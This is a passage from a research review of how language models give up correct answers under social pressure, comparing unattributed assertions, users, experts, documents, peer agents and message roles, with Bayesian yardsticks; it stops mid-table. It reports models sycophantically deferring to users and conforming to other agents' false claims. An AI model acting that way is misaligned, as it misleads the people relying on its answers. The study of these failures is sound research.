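The last variant kept the same six assertions and changed only a short prefix describing their source. It used the same two models on two question sets, where rates were generally much higher. With no prefix, the models changed 97.0% of their correct answers. The rate was 91.5% when the prefix attributed the assertions to "a person", 98.9% for "a retrieved reference", and 52.0% when it called them an unrelated random string. When the models were simply asked again, the rate was 7.5%, so even text labeled as irrelevant raised harmful revision by more than 44 percentage points.

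The models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92. High confidence at the first reading offered only limited protection, since the no-source rate was still between 52% and 70% on questions where that confidence had exceeded 0.99.

### Misleading and correcting

A repeated answer moves these models about equally whether it is right or wrong. When the six unattributed lines contained the right answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 7.6% after a plain re-ask. That is a gain of 55.5 points, while wrong lines did 56.2 points of harm. For the expert panel, the benefit was 70.8 points and the harm was 69.1.

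Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached a different conclusion with four of the same models and the same seven question sets. Six simulated peers with ordinary names gave answers but no reasons. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, the rate of harmful revision was 62.9%, compared with 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six agreed on the right answer, the rate of beneficial revision was 51.5%, compared with 32.7% for a split group. Wrong agreement therefore raised the harmful rate by 47.3 points (odds ratio 28.5), while right agreement raised the beneficial rate by only 18.8 points (odds ratio 5.2).

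Much of this asymmetry comes from the baseline. In the split group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer therefore led each wrong answer by three votes to one, so the group already helped models keep correct answers and fix some wrong ones. The plain re-ask is a more neutral baseline, and with it the asymmetry nearly vanishes in Hu and Qu's data. Hu and Qu also pushed each model's most tempting error, whereas Qu and colleagues chose the wrong answer at random, which should have made their models harder to mislead. Qu and colleagues also note that questions a model got wrong at first are probably harder, which limits how much any peer can help.

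Individual models showed little sign of distinguishing good advice from bad. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were unanimously right. Gemma seldom changed its answer in either case (18.4% and 5.0%). Two instructions mostly made the models less likely to change their answers. When peers were unanimous, telling the models to think step by step cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5%. Asking them to reflect on the conversation before a final answer had a similar effect, with rates of 41.2% and 33.4%.

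### Evidence or acceptance

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people follow a group. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises them as informational influence, which means believing that the group's judgment is more accurate, and normative influence, which means conforming to gain approval. Hu and Qu attribute most of their effect to informational influence. A reference work cannot give approval, yet it changed as many answers as the expert panel did.

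Their argument is good evidence against a normative explanation of the no-source baseline. It is weaker evidence for an informational one, because a model might simply tend to repeat an answer in its prompt, which would be neither normative nor informational. The random-string result fits this possibility, since text labelled as irrelevant should carry almost no evidential weight. The test with a nonexistent option cannot rule it out, because Hu and Qu counted only the probabilities of valid option letters, so a tendency to copy "E" would not have shown up as revision. The fall from 97.0% to 52.0% does show that the description of the text matters, so treating text as evidence and copying it may both contribute.

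Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for normative influence in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana, a question with no correct answer. The prompt assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and stated that its peers preferred the other. Two versions of the prompt differed only in the sentence describing the ballot, which said either that it was secret or that every member would see who had voted for what. With four peers, four of the six models sided with the others more often when the vote was public. Telling the models that the vote would count in a performance review raised conformity in five of the six, including GPT-5.1, which had barely responded to the public ballot.

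Ballot secrecy provides no evidence about which fruit looks better, so informational influence can't explain these differences. A model trained on human writing may continue the scene as a cautious employee would, without wanting approval, but its behaviour still depends on the social setting.

The study reveals little about knowledge conflicts, however, because the prompt supplied the model's preference, so the model had no knowledge to abandon. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that both studies tested, behaved very differently in the two. In the tests of Bito and colleagues, it did not conform when the ballot was public, when the vote counted in a performance review, or even when the prompt said that the peers had inspected the room. Its conformity did rise when the prompt described past meetings in which others had backed the speaker. In Hu and Qu's test, it abandoned 68.6% of its correct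 answers in favor of unattributed text. Bito and colleagues also found that the sentences about the public ballot and the room inspection changed the early layers of Llama 3.1 70B in different directions. They suggest that separate mechanisms are involved, but two sentences with different meanings might produce different changes anyway.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both influences in one task in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*. Nine models each received a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, with a stated accuracy for each item. A reasoner who followed the rules of probability would give every item a weight of 1. In a legal task where each item was right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81. When the items were more accurate, the models underweighted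 both the decisions and the clue. Zhong and colleagues call the overweighting "normative-like", but it could equally come from poor handling of probabilities close to one half.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports a more direct test on factual questions, which varied who would see the answer. A user endorsed a wrong option to four recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The prompt said either that the user would see the reply and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount either way. A side task, in which the best choice depended on who received the reply, checked that the models could use this information. If the models had been trying to please the user, the effect should have been weaker when only the grader would see the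 reply. The test would not detect a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the reply, which training on human approval could still have produced.

There is little sign that models yield on factual questions to gain acceptance, but Bito and colleagues' experiment shows that they can respond to social stakes when no fact is in dispute. When a group of agents chooses a plan or a design, the task may be more like the fruit vote than like an exam question.

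### Whether a bare assertion has a speaker

Hu and Qu inserted their unattributed lines after the model's first answer, where the user's next message would go in a chat, together with the request to answer again. The lines followed the words "The following text appeared before your final answer". This wording names no speaker, but a model could still take the lines as the user's own view, or as something the user thought worth passing on. Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" to mean only that the prompt contains no explicit attribution.

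Models may attribute a statement with no named speaker to the user, which could make them more likely to accept it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) found that models shifted their beliefs much more in response to a belief presented as the user's than to the same belief from a third party. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. If a model attributes the bare lines to the user, adding "Person 1" should lower the harmful revision rate, because the claim then comes from a stranger. The rate fell in four of Hu and Qu's six models.

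A simpler explanation for the same drop is that the model gives more weight to a flat statement than to a report of what somebody said. The corrupted log is also evidence against the implied-user explanation, because its rate stayed near the baseline even though the prompt presented the text as damaged output from elsewhere. A better test would move the same lines, unchanged, out of the user's turn.

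If a model assumes that the user made an unattributed statement, the source increment of −9.1 points for numbered people would measure the difference between a stranger and the user, rather than between a stranger and no speaker. The sceptic's general point would still hold, since deferring to a user is also a weakness of single models. But the 66.5% would partly measure sycophancy, so it could not serve as a neutral baseline for comparing users with peers.

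### Larger models

Hu and Qu's models were small by the standards of 2026. Within the Qwen family, larger models did worse, with the no-source rate rising from 62.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.3% at 3 billion and 91.8% at 7 billion. But a trend across three small models is a poor guide to much larger ones.

Recent models still move toward a group's answer, but more selectively. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to find which words each model used on its own. Each model then chose between two words after reading that the other participants had all picked the one it favoured less. With ten participants, the share choosing that word rose by 49 percentage points if it was another of the model's own frequent words. The share rose by 30 points if the model had never produced the word but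 it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and did not rise if the word was far from the favourite in meaning. This pattern fits informational influence better than normative influence, because models yielding to gain acceptance should sometimes have chosen the distant words too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, however, describe yielding to words the model had never produced as closer to normative influence. Choosing between two suitable words is a much smaller concession than giving up a correct answer.

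Even models of the same generation from one developer can differ widely in how often they accept suggestions. Shapira and colleagues ran a test in which half of the user's suggestions were right, and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Opus 5 was also much less likely to accept suggestions from sources that the prompt described as reliable.

None of these experiments on recent models tested an assertion without a source, so the 81% share describes only six small models answering mostly multiple-choice questions. A model that resists unsupported claims might make harmful revisions about as often after an unsourced assertion as after simply being asked again. A credible speaker could then account for most of the harmful revision that remained.

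## Users, documents, experts and other models as sources

The six small models in Hu and Qu's test gave up more correct answers when a panel of expert professors stated the false one than when nobody did. The equal-response claim implies that this should not happen. But a model that gave every source the same weight would handle evidence badly, because a textbook is right more often than a stranger. To show that a model is at fault when a source label changes its answers, we therefore need a standard for how much weight the source deserves.

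### How far one source should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief, provides such a standard. Let $s$ stand for the event that a source says "B". Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid s)}{P(A \mid s)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(s \mid B)}{P(s \mid A)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the source is to say "B" if B is right than if A is right.

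Take a question with four options. A model gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.06, and a source that is right 80% of the time says B. If B is right, the source says so with probability 0.8. If A is right, the source makes a mistake with probability 0.2. Assuming its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it then says B with probability 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.067 = 12, and the odds of B to A become

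$$\frac{0.06}{0.90} \times 12 = 0.8.$$

The model should keep A, which is still the better answer, but lower its confidence in A from 0.90 to about 0.54 and raise its confidence in B to about 0.43. Switching to B would be justified only if the source were right more than five times in six.

If the model had started with 0.70 on A and 0.20 on B, the same message would have raised the odds of B over A to about 3.4, and switching would have been reasonable even if B later proved false. Shapira and colleagues judge revisions by the support available when the model answers. The harmful revision rate depends only on the outcome, so it can include revisions that were reasonable given the information the model had.

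The likelihood ratio also depends on which wrong answers the source gives. If the source always answers B when it is wrong, perhaps because B is the tempting error, the ratio is only 4 and the odds end at 0.27. A peer that runs the same model on the same prompt may deserve no weight. It would answer B in about 6% of its samples whichever option was right, so its answer adds nothing for a receiver that already has access to its own probabilities.

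In most real exchanges nobody knows these numbers, so Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a yardstick and do not claim that models follow it.

### Users against documents

Li and colleagues compared how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families respond to claims from users and from documents. The multiple-choice questions either tested everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) or were made from school maths problems (GSM8K). Each prompt began with a claim from a user, a document or both, and the claim could be right or wrong. The same sentence templates were used for both sources, so the claims differed mainly in their attribution.

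When a user gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned their own correct one about 59% of the time on average, compared with 69% when a document gave it. They also adopted correct suggestions slightly more often from documents (90%) than from users (87%). Documents had more influence whether they were right or wrong, so the lower rate of harmful revision for users does not mean that the models were better at detecting users' mistakes.

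Li and colleagues also estimated how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer, then divided the user's factor by the document's. This ratio was below 1, meaning the document's claim had the larger effect, in 39 of the 54 pairings of a model with a question set. It averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model to 1.55 for Llama 3.1 70B, both on CommonsenseQA. The ratio comes from correct claims, so the adherence rates of 0.41 and 0.31 are more direct evidence about false ones.

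Documents gained influence relative to users during post-training, when developers train a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. The average ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it in the Llama family, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 family. This is surprising if post-training mainly teaches models to please users. However, the ratio can fall even when users gain influence. On CommonsenseQA, the factor for a correct user claim rose from 10.1 to 15.9 in Qwen3-8B when the model answered without first reasoning, but the document's factor rose a little faster. In Llama 3 70B, the user's factor fell from 12.9 to 7.0.

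These differences contradict the equal-response claim for many of the models, but three other results put the size of the gap in proportion.

- The user-to-document ratio was about 0.85 when the claim was a bare statement of the answer. It rose to 0.97 and 0.99 on the two question sets when GPT-4o had written a claim that fitted the question's context. Agents usually send each other reasons along with answers, so the label may matter less in their messages than in a one-line test.
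- One line of instructions changed Qwen3-8B's resistance as much as the source did. In its reasoning mode, the model kept correct answers against wrong claims at a rate of 0.453 under neutral instructions. The rate was 0.332 when the instructions told it to rely only on the user, and 0.565 when they told it to rely only on its own knowledge.
- Some of the answers that models abandoned were probably guesses. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered only 32% of the maths questions correctly without help, so many of its correct answers must have been luck, and giving up a lucky guess is not much of a failure.

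As a remedy, Li and colleagues also gave two models further training on mixed user and document claims. Qwen3-8B's rate of keeping correct answers against wrong claims rose from 0.18 to 0.67, but its rate of accepting right claims fell from 0.92 to 0.65. For Llama 3 8B, the first rate rose from 0.25 to 0.59 and the second fell from 0.86 to 0.65. When the user and the document disagreed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 59.9% to 73.7%. The training was worthwhile on these questions, although it also made the models harder to correct.

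### Four recent models

Shapira and colleagues used a wider range of sources with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and the main tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly unaided. The prompt then added one sentence in favour of a wrong option, which the researchers chose by asking a Llama model which wrong option was most plausible. The sentence named one of these sources:

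- the user ("I believe the answer is …")
- a neutral third party, such as a friend or "someone else"
- a professor or other expert
- a textbook, encyclopedia or peer-reviewed reference
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

Every kind of source led models to adopt false answers. Experts, references and the tool did so far more often than the user, who did so more often than the neutral third party. When the user and an outside source each backed a different wrong option, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. The researchers swapped which source backed which option and reversed the order of the statements, so neither the options nor the statement order can explain this result.

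None of the source descriptions in the appendix refers to another language model. The closest are the lookup tool and an unspecified "independent source". The study therefore shows that recent models respond to a source's credibility, but it does not show how much credibility they give another agent.

In a further test, the prompt said that an independent source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models adopted its wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. That is the right direction, and the Bayesian standard can show which of those adoptions were errors. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. For a model that starts with 0.90 on A and 0.06 on B, the odds of B to A after the source says B depend on how its mistakes are distributed:

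| Stated accuracy | Odds if mistakes fall evenly on nine wrong options | Odds if every mistake falls on B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 5.40 | 0.60 |

At this level of confidence, no model should adopt the answer of a source with a stated accuracy of 20% or 50%. Following the 90% source is reasonable under the first assumption and an error under the second. The second assumption has some support here because the researchers deliberately chose the most tempting wrong option, but the model couldn't have known that from the prompt. Confident models following the 20% source would therefore be the clearest evidence of excessive deference.

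Some models gave very little weight to any source. In the test where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 27% of the suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, so it rejected many correct ones. It was equally unreceptive to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources.

Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. The prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to accept suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools. Across the interventions on the recent models, the drop in accepting users' suggestions and the drop for other sources had a correlation of 0.87. Removing a small set of weights linked to sycophancy also reduced both in two smaller models. Telling agents to resist mistaken users may therefore also make them resist useful messages from other agents,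 although this study did not test such messages.

In the private-grader test, hiding the reply from the user made little difference, but both versions of the prompt told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. This instruction may have weakened any tendency to please the user in both conditions, so the test is better evidence about models given such an instruction than about ordinary conversation.

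### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) makes the comparison missing from those experiments by attributing the same answer to human experts, friends or other language models. Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets: reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt reported the source's answer without reasons, for example "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The group had one, three, five or nine members, and its unanimous answer was right about half the time.

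With nine members, the models gave the group's wrong answer at these rates:

| Question set | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The rates for friends were within two points of those for other language models. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they are not harmful revision rates. On reading comprehension, the models got 10% to 12% of questions wrong without any group. Nine experts therefore added about 25 points to the error rate, while nine other language models added only about 4 to 6, which suggests that the label "LLM" alone had little influence.

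For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far the group's wrong answer moved the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the reading questions. The log-odds shifted by 7.97 for nine experts, 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. A Bayesian reasoner would shift by the same amounts if each of the nine were an independent adviser who was right 71%, 60% or 56% of the time, respectively, so the model gave each expert a rather modest weight. This calculation assumes that the members judged independently and that the model's probabilities are accurate, and nine copies of one model would not judge independently. It still shows why following nine unanimous experts to a wrong answer is not necessarily a fault.

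A second experiment gave models two different answers, one from a human and one from another language model. When the human was an expert, models changed about 7% to 13% of their original answers, and 81% to 95% of those changes went towards the expert, depending on the question set. When the human was a friend, models changed about 4% to 10% of their answers, and only 28% to 40% of those changes went towards the friend, so most went towards the other language model. The published example puts the language model's answer last, which may have helped it against the friend.

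An AI source can have more influence on a model when it is described as a specialist. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked five models a yes-or-no question about an excerpt from a medical abstract, a scientific abstract or a contract. They then told the model, without giving reasons, that "another assistant" disagreed or that another assistant "specialized in the domain" disagreed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant had no stated expertise and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

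The prompts in that test also differed in the amount of filler text, so Tang and Lin ran a stricter comparison with no filler, in which both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label raised the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the pooled increase was 2.0 points. Because the content was identical and both sources were AI assistants, these results are clean evidence against the equal-response claim for these models, although the label's effect is small compared with that of the disagreement itself.

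The wording of the specialist's description also mattered. Adding "but they may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of changed answers from 7.8% to 1.4%, while adding a good track record raised Grok 4.5's from 8.0% to 12.0%. Developers often give agents titles such as "researcher" or "fact-checker" to divide the work, and these results suggest that a title may also make an agent's mistakes more influential.

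### When changing answers pays

Tang and Lin express the cost of revision in a simple condition. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $h$ the rate at which the model changes correct answers, and $b$ the rate at which it changes wrong ones. On a question with two options, every changed wrong answer becomes correct, so revision raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,b > a\,h, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

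A model that starts at 90% accuracy has to change wrong answers more than nine times as often as correct ones for its accuracy to improve. In the test with identical arguments, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8%, so it needed a ratio of about 11. After the specialist disagreed, it changed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its correct ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Its accuracy fell by 19.7 points because it had few wrong answers to correct and many correct ones to lose.

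Of all the models Tang and Lin tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 met the condition when a specialist disagreed without giving reasons, and it hardly changed any answers. But the experiment favored keeping the first answer, because the supposed specialist always contradicted it, whether or not it was correct. When the model was right 91.8% of the time, the specialist was right only 8.2% of the time, and the prompt didn't disclose this. A model that reasonably assumed a specialist is usually right would therefore lose accuracy. The losses do predict what happens in a system where one agent's job is to object to everything.

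### A peer's track record

An agent in a long-running system can see how its peers have answered before. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a test styled as a quiz contest, which gives a model this kind of history. The prompt shows earlier questions with the model's and its peers' answers, then a new question with the peers' answers. The researchers varied the number of peers and how often they had agreed with the model before, from never to always.

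For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, these shares of initially correct answers became wrong:

| Peers' answer to the new question | Peers had never agreed before | Peers had always agreed before |
|---|---|---|
| The most plausible wrong answer | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| The least plausible wrong answer | 26.4% | 48.8% |
| The same correct answer | 4.6% | 0.8% |

Peers' errors did more damage when the peers had a history of agreeing with the model. That history had a smaller effect on their corrections. When the model was wrong and its peers gave the right answer, it corrected itself 67.1% of the time if they had never agreed with it before and 72.5% of the time if they always had. When peers had always agreed with the model, their implausible errors did slightly more harm than their plausible ones, whereas plausible errors usually do more harm in documents.

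This history, which Song and colleagues called "trust", records how often a peer agreed with the model, not how often the peer was right. A peer that repeats all the model's answers is right exactly as often as the model is. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, replaced "trust" with "rapport" and also reports that larger models resisted social influence better.

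The left-hand column is the strongest sign of error. If the model's past answers were mostly right, peers who had never agreed with it had been mostly wrong. Their answer to the new question should then have counted for little, or even against the option they chose. The model still abandoned between a quarter and a third of its correct answers when these peers backed a wrong one, compared with fewer than one in twenty when they backed the right one. The history did not mark which answers had been correct, so this would be justified only if the model seriously doubted its own record.

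### A model's own answer against a peer's

In a debate, each agent usually sees its own last answer next to a peer's, with labels showing which is which. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested the effect of those labels. They ran groups of five identical agents, showed each agent one peer's answer, and looked only at cases where the agent and its peer disagreed. They defined conformity as the share of these cases in which the agent takes the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeats its own.

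Their model of the process gives each possible answer a weight $\alpha$ for the agent's existing belief. Reading the two answers then adds a weight $w_{\text{peer}}$ to the peer's answer and $w_{\text{self}}$ to the agent's own. If $T$ is the total of all the weights afterwards, the difference between conformity and obstinacy is

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer's answer}} - \alpha_{\text{own answer}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{T}.$$

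The first bracket is the difference in belief, and the second is what Choi and colleagues call identity bias. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 5 on its own answer and 3 on the peer's, then adds 1 to its own weight and 4 to the peer's because of who gave each answer. It follows the peer with probability 7/13 and repeats its own answer with probability 6/13, so the label has outweighed its initial preference.

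To measure the bias, Choi and colleagues removed the labels that told the agent which of two answers was its own. Qwen2.5-32B's conformity on MMLU exceeded its obstinacy by 0.608 with the labels, and the gap fell to 0.024 without them. Conformity exceeded obstinacy in most combinations of model and question set, though Mistral 7B showed the opposite bias on maths problems.

Identical agents make this a good test because two answers sampled from the same model are equally likely to be right before their content is considered. If the labels have no effect, the gap should average zero. A gap of 0.6 therefore departs from the Bayesian standard, which would weight the two answers equally.

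For the same reason, the bias need not reduce accuracy. When two copies with the same information disagree, the peer is right as often as the agent, so taking the peer's answer is on average as good as the agent keeping its own. But the bias can spread errors when the copies have different information, for example when only the peer has read a false document. Removing labels would weaken the bias, though it would also hide good reasons to favour one agent over another, such as access to a better source.

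### Why the rankings disagree

Language models can rank sources consistently by credibility when they have no prior knowledge of the facts in question. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two tables about a fictional person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers measured how naming the sources changed the probability a model assigned to each version. Government sources had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

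The four types of source did not include another AI model. The experiment also tested only which of two unfamiliar claims the model preferred, not whether either would override something it already knew. A source label could decide every such choice and still be too weak to change a correct answer the model was confident in.

Set side by side, the studies give several orderings:

| Study | Order of influence | What the model had to decide |
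|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Document above user, in most models | Whether to keep its own answer |
| Shapira and colleagues | Expert, reference or tool above user, user above neutral third party | Whether to keep a correct answer |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | Human expert above friend and other language model | Whether to match a reported answer |
| Choi and colleagues | Peer above self, in most cases | Which of two earlier answers to repeat |
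| Schuster and colleagues | Government above newspaper, newspaper above individuals | Which unfamiliar claim to accept |

Some of the disagreements come from how influence is measured. In Bajaj and Tiganj's first experiment, friends and other language models had almost equal influence, but the language model had more when the two contradicted each other. Presenting two conflicting sources together can reveal a small difference that barely affects how often each one sways the model when presented alone. Consistent with this, the language models shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds somewhat more than the friends did.

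Studies also differ in how they present a claim without a source. Schuster and colleagues marked the unattributed table "No source available", which might act as a warning, while Hu and Qu used bare assertions with no such notice. All 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study favoured a claim with a named source over one without, whereas in four of Hu and Qu's six models, claims from people identified only by number were less persuasive than claims with no speaker.

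Results also differ between models. Llama models gave users more weight than documents before post-training, but usually did the reverse afterwards. Tang and Lin's specialist label made most models change more answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could override the usual ranking even within one model.

None of these studies compares a user, a document and another language model in one design. Their results can be loosely linked because one of Shapira and colleagues' neutral third parties was a friend. If users have more influence than friends, and friends have about as much as other language models, then a false claim from an unnamed AI peer should do less harm than the same claim from the user, and much less than one from a document or expert. This is a prediction to test, because the studies used different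 models, questions and wordings. It also applies only to sources identified by a bare label. An agent introduced as a specialist, with a long record of agreement and an argument for its answer, could well have more influence than an ordinary user.

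## Message roles: user turn, tool result, earlier assistant turn

A developer has to choose the role of a peer's message as well as its wording. A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and which role it has. Moving a sentence from a user turn to a tool result therefore changes the sequence the model receives, even if the wording stays the same.

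In the running example, the developer can pass the first agent's answer, Wang, to the second agent in at least three ways. The program could paste it into the user turn below the question, return it as the output of a tool that consults a teammate, or insert it as an assistant turn, as if the second agent had written it earlier. The third case can happen when several agents write to one shared transcript.

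A fair test of the equal-response claim keeps the message role fixed. If documents arrived as tool results and peer answers arrived in user turns, the experiment could not separate the effect of the role from the effect of the source.

### One jury in three roles

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, presented the same false testimony under different message roles. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 multiple-choice questions in history, government and philosophy. On its own, the model gave each correct answer a probability above 0.8. Three other small models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, served as a jury. For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option and had each juror write two or three persuasive sentences for it. They reused these texts in all conditions, so the jurors never responded to the Llama model.

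In the first version, a single user turn contained the question, the three named jurors' answers and a closing statement that all three models agreed. In the second, each juror's answer appeared in its own assistant turn, under the juror's name. In the third, an assistant turn introduced a query to a panel of AI models, and a tool result contained all three answers.

Every prompt in the main comparison ended with the words "The correct answer is (", so the model had to produce an option letter next. Kumarappan and Mujoo recorded the network's internal state at that point, in layer 25 of 32, and checked whether it was closer to the states typical of the wrong answer or of the right one. Their "yield" is the share of questions on which it was closer to the wrong one. It is a proxy for the harmful revision rate because it is based on internal states rather than the letters the model produced.

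| Role of the jury's text | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments | Persuasive arguments without the closing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turn | 75.75% | 30.25% | 35.75% |
| Model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 93.0% | 70.25% |
| Tool result | 98.0% | 99.75% | 81.25% |

Moving the jury out of the user turn raised the yield by about 22 points. The difference was much larger when the arguments were poor. Nearly nonsensical arguments reduced the yield by 45 points in a user turn, by only 5 in an assistant turn, and not at all in a tool result.

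Two AI judges estimated that between 15% and 22% of the persuasive arguments accidentally supported the right answer, compared with about 2% of the weak ones. When Kumarappan and Mujoo excluded every question where this happened, the yield was 85.2% in the user turn and 100% in the other two roles. The comparison in the table's last column is also imperfect because its user-turn version left out the jurors' names, their opening statements of the answer, and the closing line.

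With no jury, the yield was 44.0% when a user aggressively insisted on the wrong answer. Repeating the user's claim until the prompt was as long as the jury's raised it only to 45.5%, so length does not explain the jury's higher yield. But only the jurors gave reasons, so the 30-point gap between jury and user does not show that the model gives more weight to other models than to users.

### How much of the gap is the role

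Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the three versions as differing only in role, but their printed prompts differ in other ways too. The assistant version has extra user turns that introduce the second and third jurors, such as "Here is another model's analysis:". In the tool version, the user ends by asking for an answer "based on their analysis", which encourages the model to rely on the jury. Because of these differences, the role may account for only part of the 22 points.

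The assistant version also had a higher yield than the user version in the other three models tested. Yield rose from 87.2% to 100% in Mistral, from 15.2% to 49.1% in Gemma and from 8.3% to 43.2% in Qwen. These three models had also made up the jury, so each read one argument labeled with its own name.

Results from base models, which have had no training in how an assistant should treat each role, suggest that chat training is not the main cause. The base version of Llama went from 75.9% in the user turn to 100% in the assistant turns, Mistral's from 58.2% to 96.3%, and Qwen's from 4.8% to 92.1%. Only Gemma's stayed level, at about 57%. If one party in a transcript has already given the same wrong answer three times, that may be enough to make a model trained only to predict the next token give it again.

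The forced ending could raise the yield, because it rules out a reasoned or hedged reply. When Kumarappan and Mujoo removed it, the yield was between 43% and 49% in every condition, as if roles and arguments made no difference. They traced this to a measurement error. They had taken their reference states from the position just after the opening bracket, and these states did not fit the position where an unforced reply begins.

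After recalibrating, they repeated only the user-turn test with four jurors. The yield was 8.25% when all four gave the right answer and 68.0% when all four gave the wrong one, compared with 80.25% under the forced ending. These figures depend heavily on the calibration, since using 2,000 questions instead of 400 changed them to 38.5% and 49.25%. The jury probably affects unforced replies less, but there is no valid comparison of the three roles without the forced ending.

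### The same lookup, called or reported

Shapira and colleagues separated message role from claimed source more cleanly in their tests of four recent models. In one condition, the model had to call a tool described as providing the answer to the current question, and the tool returned a wrong option. In another, the user reported that the tool had returned this option. Both conditions attributed the wrong option to the tool, but the second presented it in a user turn instead of a tool result.

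The user's report influenced most of the models nearly as much as the real tool result. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a lookup persuades models mainly because it looks like good evidence, and only partly because of the channel it arrives through. For these newer models, saying that a tool produced an answer seems to matter more than putting the answer in the tool role.

### Codes that no model could know

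An agent's unchecked guess can also come back later as a tool result. In an example from Bronder (2026), *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, an agent concludes without checking that a customer has the enterprise plan and saves the conclusion as a note. Days later, a memory tool returns the note with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like something the system looked up. A peer's guess in a shared store could return in the same way.

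Bronder tested a simple version of this with Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item by answering AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or ABSTAIN if the conversation gave it no sufficient basis for an answer. One message contained a code for the item. Because the items were invented, the model had no earlier answer to give up, so a harmful revision rate cannot be calculated. The experiments measure uptake, or how readily the model adopts a claim, rather than how readily a claim overrides what the model knows. Bronder notes that a model that adopts the code may simply be doing the task competently.

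In the first two studies, the user asked the model to retrieve a record, a tool result returned one, and an earlier assistant turn then made a statement. Either the record or the statement gave a code for the item in question, and the other was about a different item. The table shows how often the model adopted a false code.

| Study | No claim | Earlier assistant statement | Tool result | Tool result marked "unchecked" | Announced text in the user turn |
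|---|---|---|---|---|---|
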